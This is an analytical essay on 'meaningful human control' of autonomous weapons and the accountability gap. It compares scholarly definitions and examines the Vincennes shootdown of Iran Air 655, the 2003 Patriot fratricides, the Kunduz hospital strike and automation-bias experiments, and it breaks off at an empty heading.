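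The borrowed tests fit weapons imperfectly. The court in the Nicaragua case was deciding whether a state had to answer for an armed group, not whether any individual was guilty. More importantly, a weapon can depend completely on a person who has very little control over it. An engineer can guarantee dependence with a switch, but control also requires the person at the switch to know enough to make a real choice.

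*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without anyone approving each shot. A person sets the rules of engagement, switches the system on and can switch it off. If dependence on a person strictly means human input for every shot, the proposal bans these defences, which armies have used for decades with little controversy. But if switching the system on is enough, the proposal permits nearly every autonomous weapon, including Sparrow's aircraft.

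### What the definitions require of the person

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. *Key elements of meaningful human control*, by the group's managing partner, Richard Moyes (2016), gives the full wording as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* reports that the idea became so popular that some lawyers thought it was already binding customary law, although there was no consensus on what it required.

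The 2013 paper set three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, set a higher standard in 2014. It said a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one can recall a catapult's stone after launch. They argue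 that if almost no one in the history of war has had meaningful control, the concept cannot show what is new about autonomy.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that fits weapons which armies already use without controversy. Theirs has three parts:

1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
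3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have proper training.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each shot or to be able to recall a missile. A person can control a fire-and-forget weapon by understanding beforehand what it will do.

Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff developed a fuller version in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), which lists four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. The intervention may come from another system instead of a person, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. But a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, so a general's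 orders for a campaign are not enough, and the weapon may not move from one attack to the next without an order.

Both the 2013 paper and the version by Roff and Moyes treat accountability as part of control. That is reasonable in a checklist for governments, but it creates a problem for the accountability argument. If control by definition includes someone being accountable, then "no accountability without control" is also true by definition and gives no independent reason to want control. Horowitz and Scharre avoid this circularity by treating accountability as a result of informed decisions. Their version leaves open whether a person with that much information could justly be blamed.

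Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a theory of free will to try to explain how a person can be responsible for what a machine does. They side with compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some other philosophers think people are responsible only if their choices are free of such causes, and on that view it is hard to see how a person could be responsible for a machine's actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's compatibilist account, in which people control what they do if it results from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own.

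They derive two conditions from this. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander would want to hold fire if a school bus stopped beside the target. A weapon that strikes anyway fails to track the commander's reasons, even if the commander launched it and was watching. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Meaningful human control* requires this human to have a proper moral understanding of the situation and of the system's effects in it.

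In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) begin by assigning three roles to the person who controls a weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", the person meets the legal conditions for responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about life and death. An earlier working paper (Amoroso and Tamburrini 2019) split the requirement for human control into the quality of human involvement, which depends on training and design, and the powers reserved for human operators.

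Campaigners usually define control by the decisions it covers. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, defines it as control over selecting and engaging targets, including when, where and how people use a weapon and against whom. Sehrawat (2025), in *Autonomous weapon systems and meaningful human control*, treats it as the degree of human agency and moral responsibility that remains in decisions to use force. A court would need a threshold on this scale to decide whether to convict or acquit, though the scale itself may describe military practice well.

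### Pressing a button when a light comes on

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate control that is not meaningful with an example they credit to Peter Asaro. Someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Replacing the bulb with a computer screen reading "target confirmed" changes little. Project Ploughshares, in *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, reports broad agreement that merely approving an AI's suggestions is not enough. However, the definitions exclude the person at the button for different reasons, and some less clearly than others.

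| Definition | Does the person at the button have control? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Akkus | Unclear | The weapon cannot fire without the press, but the person has no part in selecting the target |
| Article 36 (2013) | No | The person acts, but does not know why the computer suggested the target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | The press is a reflex, and the person cannot tell whether the strike is lawful |
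| Roff and Moyes | No | They expressly exclude pressing "fire" on a computer's indication "without cognitive clarity or awareness" |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, but the system may still be under control | Someone else in the chain may understand what the weapon will do |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | The person cannot catch an error and lacks the knowledge that criminal liability requires |

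The dependence rule is the weakest of the proposals because, by itself, a requirement that a weapon cannot fire without human input is met by a person who merely presses the button. Akkus can exclude that person only by also requiring them to be responsible for selecting the target, which again raises the question of what they must know.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a different answer because their conditions apply to the whole system. The person at the button may provide no useful control while a commander understands the weapon, the target and the risk. The system could then pass the tracing test, and the commander would be accountable for the strike. A prosecutor would be wrong to charge the person at the button just for being the last human to touch the weapon.

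Better equipment would not necessarily give the operator control of the weapon. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists several ways in which an operator's awareness can fail. The operator may not understand how the system reaches its decisions, may trust it too readily (automation bias, which has been measured in experiments), or may know too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly. A live camera feed and an extra minute would help with the last problem, but would do little for an operator who has never learned what kinds of object the software misidentifies as tanks.

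### The pilot and the coordinates

People who decide only the last step are harder to classify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and able to influence one part of a process, yet have no influence over other parts that matter more morally. Such a person may know as little about the target, and defer as much to others, as someone whose presence is only a formality.

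In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof examines how human control works in military targeting. She writes that states and scholars agree that weapons should be under meaningful human control, but that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Its meaning is unclear even in an ordinary planned air strike with no autonomous weapon.

NATO doctrine divides targeting into six phases. Commanders set objectives, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, the forces plan and fly the mission, and others assess the result. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot who enters in the fifth phase, after lawyers, staff and commanders have authorised the strike. The pilot may be responsible for carrying out the mission but not for identifying or selecting the target. Sensors and computers supply all the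 information the pilot has before releasing the bomb, and computers help guide it.

Suppose the coordinates belong to a barracks that the enemy left last week, where displaced families now sleep. The pilot arrives at night above thick cloud with a satellite-guided bomb. The mission folder contains the coordinates, a description of the building and an estimate of civilian harm, all prepared before the families came. The pilot can check that the bomb has received the right coordinates, but not whether the building is still a military target. The pilot therefore knows no more about who is inside than the person at the button does.

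The two are still in different positions. The pilot understands what the bomb will do, had hours to read the folder and ask questions, and can refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. The pilot also has reason to rely on the others, because trained people assigned to check the target have done so. Horowitz and Scharre accept such reliance as long as it "does not mean blind trust or abrogating moral judgment". Each person is responsible for their own part, and those who chose the target are responsible for that choice.

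In a similar case on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on a building in Belgrade that the CIA had identified as a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. The crew had hit the coordinates they were given. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the crew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency's officials had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six, and the United States paid compensation.

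Clearing the crew was surely right, since they had no reason to doubt the target and no means of checking it. Investigators could also trace the mistake to the people who made it, though the consequences for them were mild. They could do so because people had selected the target. If software had proposed the embassy and an analyst had approved it after a glance, the crew would have been just as innocent, but investigators might have found that a program, rather than a person, had really chosen the building.

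Narrow human involvement therefore becomes more troubling as software takes over the earlier steps. Bo objects to picturing military AI as a single automated weapon, because armies mostly combine people and machines in teams. She wants a legal framework that does not place responsibility on the wrong members of those teams. A pilot who relies on an analyst shares responsibility with the analyst. If the analyst relied on a program in the same way, the analyst's share may belong to nobody, unless it falls to whoever decided to trust the program.

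### Control by an organisation

One response to the pilot example is that we should look for control in the air force, which has a great deal of it, rather than in the pilot, who has little. One of the concept's originators takes a similar view in remarks for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, where "human control" means a set of processes and rules, not physical control of the weapon. Mark Roorda, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, argues that armies can keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control by following NATO's existing targeting procedures, with proper planning and choice of weapons.

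Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes the case with an imagined drone strike. The drone predicts that a vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operators for permission to attack. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left. With one second left and no answer, the drone fires and kills six non-combatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control, which the article calls the wrong question. By far the most important decision was to build or configure the drone to treat silence as permission, and someone made that decision long before the operator saw the alert.

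One strength of this view is that an organisation can know things no operator could learn in fifteen seconds, such as how often the drone misidentifies vehicles, and can change the drone's settings. But spreading a decision over many people can leave each of them with an honest excuse. The pilot trusted the commander, who trusted the lawyer's opinion, which was based on the analyst's description of the building, so each of them could plead a mistake of fact.

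If five people each let a serious mistake through in 2% of strikes, independently of one another, and any one mistake is enough to hit the wrong building, the chance that a strike goes wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A commander who knowingly accepted that risk might be reckless. But it may be that nobody in the chain knows the figure, and each person can truthfully say they let no serious mistake through in 98% of strikes.

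Some writers therefore argue that control must rest with a person, not just the organisation. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Asaro, also cited by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, insist that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. This guarantees that an identifiable person is close to the event, but that person may know little, like the bomber crew over Belgrade, who made this kind of decision.

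*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that collective responsibility may help close the responsibility gap. It would still prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, but would allow some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions. Like the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens propose, collective responsibility suits compensation better than punishment. A prison sentence is fair only if the defendant's own share is serious enough to be a crime, and in the barracks example it may not be.

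The tracing condition is a middle position between the two views, because it allows many people to share the work but requires at least one to understand the situation and the system. Suppose an air force made one officer answerable for the whole targeting process, with a duty to measure its error rate and the power to suspend strikes. That officer would learn of the 9.6% error rate, could act on it, and could fairly be blamed for ignoring it. If the officer were so removed from the operation that they saw each building only as an entry in a table, the condition would again not be met, because approving the procedure is not enough for a proper moral understanding.

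### Control, judgement and compliance with the law

Other critics think control is the wrong standard. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) reports that the United States objects to a focus on "control". Pentagon policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgement without keeping control, as when a commander studies a patch of empty sea and then fires a torpedo that cannot be recalled. A supervisor who has an abort switch but doesn't know what the weapon is detecting has some control but hardly any basis for judgement.

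The commander with the torpedo is easier to hold accountable than the supervisor, which supports the critics. It also supports *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), which distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which the person offloads it. On this view, a weapon of the first kind can remain under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. If that is right, a weapon does not need to depend on a person at the moment of firing. But the criticism hardly affects Horowitz and Scharre's definition of control, which already consists largely of informed judgement about a weapon that works as expected.

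A more radical objection is that armies should aim to comply with the law, and should value control only as far as it helps them do so. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* urges armies to abandon the principle of "the more control, the better", because machine learning might reduce casualties, and proposes safeguards to ensure that the weapons can comply with IHL. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools in the same dispute. One sees meaningful control only as a way to make sure that people can use weapons lawfully. The other sees it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon without it is illegal even if it never breaks another rule.

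The first school has the stronger argument for anyone who cares mainly about civilian lives. If human approval makes a defensive gun so slow that rockets reach a hospital, insisting on approval is hard to defend. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose AI-controlled weapons even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that such weapons could obey the law better than human soldiers do. Their case therefore has to rest on something other than the number of violations.

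Accountability could be such a reason, because a lower rate of violations does not settle who answers for those that remain. Some writers reply that existing law already does. The chapter *Accountability*, in a book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, denies that autonomy creates a gap. *Principles into Practice*, an online guide to military AI ethics, uses the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison with a dog and its handler. If a well-trained police dog acts out of character because of an unexpected change around it, the handler has done nothing wrong, but the handler may be entirely responsible if the change was predictable or the training was poor. Roff has suggested a similar comparison with the sea mammals that navies use to find mines. Their handlers could be guilty of dereliction of duty if they failed to train and care for the animals.

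The comparison to a police dog and its handler works well when the handler is careless. But it also implies that a careful handler is innocent when the dog bites a child, so no one is to blame. Society tolerates this partly because such bites are rare and partly because police dogs don't select bombing targets.

Roff and Moyes have a better reply to those who would rely on compliance alone. The law requires people to take precautions before an "attack", but it does not fix how large an attack may be. An attack can already include several strikes on several objects. An autonomous weapon that searches for one class of target could broaden the term much further, so that an army might treat a month of strikes across a province as a single attack. A commander who made one careful legal judgement at the start could then claim to have complied, although nobody had considered the street where the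 weapon fired in the fourth week.

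## Two air defence failures: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, so they rely on machines more than most soldiers do. Horowitz and Scharre think people have meaningful control over existing air defences, but they cite the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real example of the accountability gap. In 1988, an American warship shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner that the ship's computers were tracking correctly.

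### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, late in the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), bases its findings largely on the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's path and many of the buttons the crew pressed.

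The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once, but it could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had to make that judgement.

The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes after the Vincennes had begun firing at Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew watched the radar. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on the boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran's air force also used the airport at Bandar Abbas, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

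Standing orders required American ships to label aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late. About three minutes into the flight, he saw a military identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because he had first pointed his equipment at the airfield and it did not follow a moving target automatically. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large display that the senior officers watched.

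From then on, what the crew believed and what Aegis recorded moved further and further apart.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What some of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Civilian code only, 6,160 feet, climbing | A military code, so an F-14 |
| 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Starting to descend |
| 15 | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
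| 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The aircraft did not pass through 7,800 feet again until it was falling out of the sky.

When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the crew of the Vincennes told the regional task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. The crew sent nine warnings, five of them on a military channel that airliners do not normally monitor, and nobody answered. Around this time an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

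Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from an attacker. Then a petty officer began calling out, and eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship. Rogers turned the firing key at about nine or ten miles, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later. He had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had under a minute for the final decision.

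The correct altitude was available throughout, but the large display could not show it, so crew members had to read it from small panels on their consoles. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had such a panel directly in front of him and passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at it. He told the inquiry, "Data to me doesn't mean anything," and explained that he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer was convinced he was watching an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the numbers to fit that belief.

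Firing took many human steps. The missile supervisor pressed one button more than twenty times before a colleague completed the authorisation. None of these steps required anyone to check what the ship was about to hit, so more such steps would probably not have saved the airliner.

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and giving off no radar signals, and judged that it was not a threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gun battle. But his judgement shows that a person could get the right answer with the data and time available.

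### What followed for the captain, the crew and the government

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently based on what he knew, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. He also wrote that if Rogers had relied only on information from Aegis, he "might not have engaged".

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the correct altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and still silent. If Crowe was right, the crew's misreading mattered less than the order to assume that aircraft from Iran were hostile. Crist had that order corrected. Crowe himself held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, although the inquiry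 records that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight.

The inquiry was not independent. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, so he was judging his own command's orders and decisions. The tapes make his account of the seven minutes hard to dispute, but his opinion that nobody was culpable deserves less deference. In ADST's oral history collection *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), one diplomat recalls hearing speculation that American forces had not been prudent enough. The diplomat could not repeat this in public.

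According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Pentagon faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Crist had also imposed an administrative censure on an officer whose name is blacked out in the published documents, but the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn in a memorandum accompanying the U.S. Department of Defense report. Rogers kept his command and later received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain.

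Relatives of the dead sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled it in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $62 million to the families of the Iranian victims, according to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, but did not admit legal liability.

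The victims' families therefore received an explanation and some money, but no one was punished.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies what the radar detects, and the system can fire automatically or wait for a person's approval.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen on board, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew therefore believed a missile was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, got no reply, and fired to defend themselves.

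The board listed several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew noticing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and had a poor picture of friendly aircraft nearby.
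- The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise general types of threat but not false alarms.

The board called this battery "autonomous" only because it was operating apart from its headquarters. A human crew decided to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

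On 2 April, another Patriot shootdown killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over Iraq. The system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that crews had kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown to prevent another accident. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. But the system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready, it could fire without a separate order.

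In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but criticised its identification of friendly aircraft, its links to other units and its largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

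The board pointed out that the Patriot's procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, and the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time.

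The Army had a reason to teach crews to trust the Patriot. In 1991 a software fault stopped a battery in Saudi Arabia from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A crew that hesitates over every alarm may let another missile through, so crews needed to know when alarms were likely to be false, but the Army had not taught them this.

### Good data ignored and bad data believed

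The crew of the Vincennes misread correct computer data about the aircraft's path, whereas the Patriot crews accepted an incorrect computer classification.

| | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Patriot and the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the person deciding know? | The aircraft was approaching and silent. His crew wrongly told him it was a descending F-14 | The screen showed an anti-radiation missile, and nothing answered the identification signal | The system reported a ballistic missile |
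| What could that person change? | He could hold fire or order a check of the altitude | The crew could hold fire, at the risk of their own lives | The commander could leave the launchers on standby, but may not have realised that readying them meant firing |
| Who faced consequences? | One officer received a censure, later withdrawn. The US government paid | No publicly known criminal charge | No publicly known criminal charge |
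| Was that deserved? | Sparing Rogers a murder trial is defensible. Withdrawing the only censure is much less so | For the crew, yes. Less clearly for those who trained and equipped them | For the commander, probably, if Scharre is right |

Rogers's involvement was more than nominal. He had the authority to decide, and his ship had the correct information, though he depended on what others told him. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a role much closer to nominal. They could refuse to fire, but they could see almost nothing that gave them a reason to. The commander in the F/A-18 case may have had even less control, since he may not have known that he was making the final decision.

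On the Vincennes, an identifiable officer could have caught the error by looking at the panel in front of him, and it is fair to ask why he did not, even allowing for the stress he was under. For the deaths of the Tornado crew, the equivalent question is better put to the people who wrote the broad criteria, planned the training and sent the Patriot unit to war without its radios than to the soldiers in the battery. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

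### Heller's objection

Heller (2023) argues that autonomous weapons create no special accountability gap, because honest human mistakes also go unpunished. His examples include a drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral, believing they are Taliban fighters, and a soldier who shoots a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. No court could convict either person of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, and their commanders would escape liability too.

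Critics often argue that autonomous weapons spread responsibility over too many people, but Heller thinks this may make convictions easier, because only one of those people needs to have known about the danger. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several officers. The commander who launched it may not have known that it could not tell them apart, but if a programmer noticed the problem in testing and said nothing, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

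A prosecutor may not even need to know which programmer was guilty. Heller cites the case of Naser Orić, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that command responsibility does not require naming the subordinate who committed the crime, as long as that person belonged to a group under the commander's control. Heller therefore expects a special gap only in the rare case where the guilty person cannot be identified and their group has no superior who can be charged.

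The Vincennes case strongly supports Heller's argument. People made the fatal errors and a person turned the firing key, yet no one stood trial for the 290 deaths. The tapes also support his point that machines leave records which help investigators. Without the tapes, the inquiry might have believed several sailors who sincerely remembered the aircraft descending.

But Rogers does not quite fit Heller's examples. The soldier with the toy is sure that he sees a grenade, whereas Rogers had heard that the aircraft might be commercial and knew that its identity was uncertain. He risked the lives of anyone on board to protect his crew. That was a crime only if recklessness is enough for guilt and the danger to the ship did not justify the risk. He may well have been innocent on both grounds, but no court ever considered them.

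The Patriot shootdowns are weaker evidence for either side of the argument, because the dead were allied airmen. Killing friendly forces by accident is not normally a violation of IHL, so there was no war crime for which anyone could have avoided responsibility. But if the descending aircraft had been an airliner, a prosecutor would have had no better case against the crew, because they would have seen the same symbol and held the same honest belief.

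### Kunduz: discipline without a trial

The American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 is a more recent human mistake with a different outcome. Afghan forces had asked for an air strike on a building the Taliban had seized. The crew of an American gunship had the right coordinates, but the aircraft had moved away to avoid a missile threat, and its targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew then looked for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital, a few hundred metres from the intended target.

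The hospital was on a list of places that American forces must not attack, but the crew did not have the list on board. Just before firing, they sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were aiming at. Headquarters had the list but failed to notice the match. The gunship fired for about half an hour.

In 2016, US Central Command announced that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

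Kunduz supports Heller's argument about criminal punishment, since an honest mistake again led to no trial. But it also shows that a military can hold people to account in other ways when it can trace what each of them did wrong. A reprimand requires that someone failed to perform a duty they could have performed, not that they meant to kill civilians or even knew they might. The officer on the Vincennes who never checked the altitude seems to meet that standard, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado mostly does not.

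### Bo's reply and Heller's answer

Bo replies that human and machine errors are too entangled to compare, because people choose the software's data and criteria, and the software then shapes what other people see and decide. She cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier conditions in the system make inevitable. The Tornado shootdown comes close to this description, and recording it as only a software error or only a crew error would leave out part of the explanation.

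She also doubts the accuracy figures that a comparison would depend on. A weapon has to recognise both what it may attack and what it may not, but armies do not always train and test for both. Good results on test data also do not guarantee good results in a new war. The Patriot illustrates both problems, since it worked well against ballistic missiles but badly among friendly aircraft. States also do not agree on how many errors are too many. Bo notes that people tolerate fewer errors from medical AI than from human doctors, so even an error rate equal to a human's might not settle the argument.

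Bo does not think the existing gap is inevitable. She blames laws written mainly for intended harm, a lack of political will, and a targeting process in which each participant can blame another. The withdrawn censure after the Vincennes shootdown fits well with a lack of political will, since the Pentagon had found a man responsible for a lesser fault and did not punish him.

She also worries that courts will blame the wrong person. She cites research on aviation accidents which found that as automation took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed with the pilot. A court seeking someone to hold responsible for the Tornado shootdown might likewise have convicted the soldier nearest the launch button, which would have closed the gap unfairly.

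Bo therefore wants lawyers to reconsider the basic elements of a war crime. They would have to decide who "launches" an attack when software carries out much of it, and under what circumstances people who develop or review a weapon are also guilty. She expects prosecutions to depend more on failures to supervise, and on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk. Proving what caused the harm may be impossible if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output. She does not propose a finished rule, so it is hard to say who would be convicted under her approach. In the Tornado case, it would at least direct attention to whoever approved such broad criteria for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

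Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers the part about comparing people and machines. He says his argument is about particular situations, so an autonomous weapon might be acceptable at sea long before it is acceptable in a city. In his view, the state that wants to use the weapon must show that it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He accepts that good statistics on human error in combat are hard to obtain, but cites psychological studies of stress, bias and lack of sleep. He adds that armies cannot train soldiers under a realistic fear of death, whereas machines do not need such training because they feel no fear. The Vincennes crew are a good example, since they had passed their drills and then misread a simple number in battle.

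Heller grants that people trust machines too much, but notes that they can also trust them too little. He concludes that we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons and out of it if we can. He does not respond to Bo's proposals on criminal law or to her fear that courts will blame the wrong person.

Heller has the better evidence that human control does not guarantee accountability. Nobody went to prison for the Vincennes shootdown or the Kunduz attack, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not by itself have led to a trial in either case. But neither case shows that the accountability gap would stay the same size if machines took over more of the decision. Fogarty thought relying on the data from Aegis might have saved the airliner. However, Aegis could not identify aircraft, and a fully automatic version programmed to treat aircraft from Iran as hostile might have fired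 sooner than Rogers did.

Bo's evidence supports a narrower claim than the one campaigners make. The Patriot shootdowns show that autonomy can move the important mistakes from the people who fire weapons to the people who design them and who train and equip the crews. Investigators are less likely to discipline this second group, and its part in any one death is harder to prove. The shootdowns do not show that autonomy lets more war criminals go free.

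Heller's advice about when to keep humans in the loop is sensible, but an army can follow it only if it knows in advance whether the machine will be reliable in the conditions where it is used. Neither the adviser on the Vincennes, who ignored accurate data, nor the Patriot crew, who believed false data, had been taught how to tell good data from bad.

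## Experiments on people who check a machine's decisions

The Patriot crews of 2003 believed a false alarm. Psychologists call this mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the Vincennes as an example of aversion, because the adviser on the ship ignored a correct altitude reading. They are wrong, however, that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner, which it could not do.

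Both mistakes matter to the argument for human control, because a person who approves whatever the machine recommends will approve its unlawful strikes, and one who overrules it for no good reason may veto lawful strikes and still let unlawful ones through. Researchers have measured these tendencies since the 1990s, first with students and pilots in simulated cockpits and more recently with soldiers and a replica of real targeting software.

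### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students could always see the gauges, which were never wrong.

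When the aid failed to announce a problem, students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same problems. Missing something because the machine did not flag it is called an error of omission. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, which is called an error of commission.

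Errors of commission and omission would leave a prosecutor with very different evidence. An officer who approves a strike on a bus has made a decision that somebody probably recorded, but a supervisor who doesn't notice that a weapon has overlooked a white flag has done nothing. Scholars disagree about whether the Rome Statute covers omissions. The newer military experiments mostly study errors of commission, which are easier to stage because a researcher only has to show people a wrong recommendation and count how many accept it.

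### Friendly or enemy aircraft

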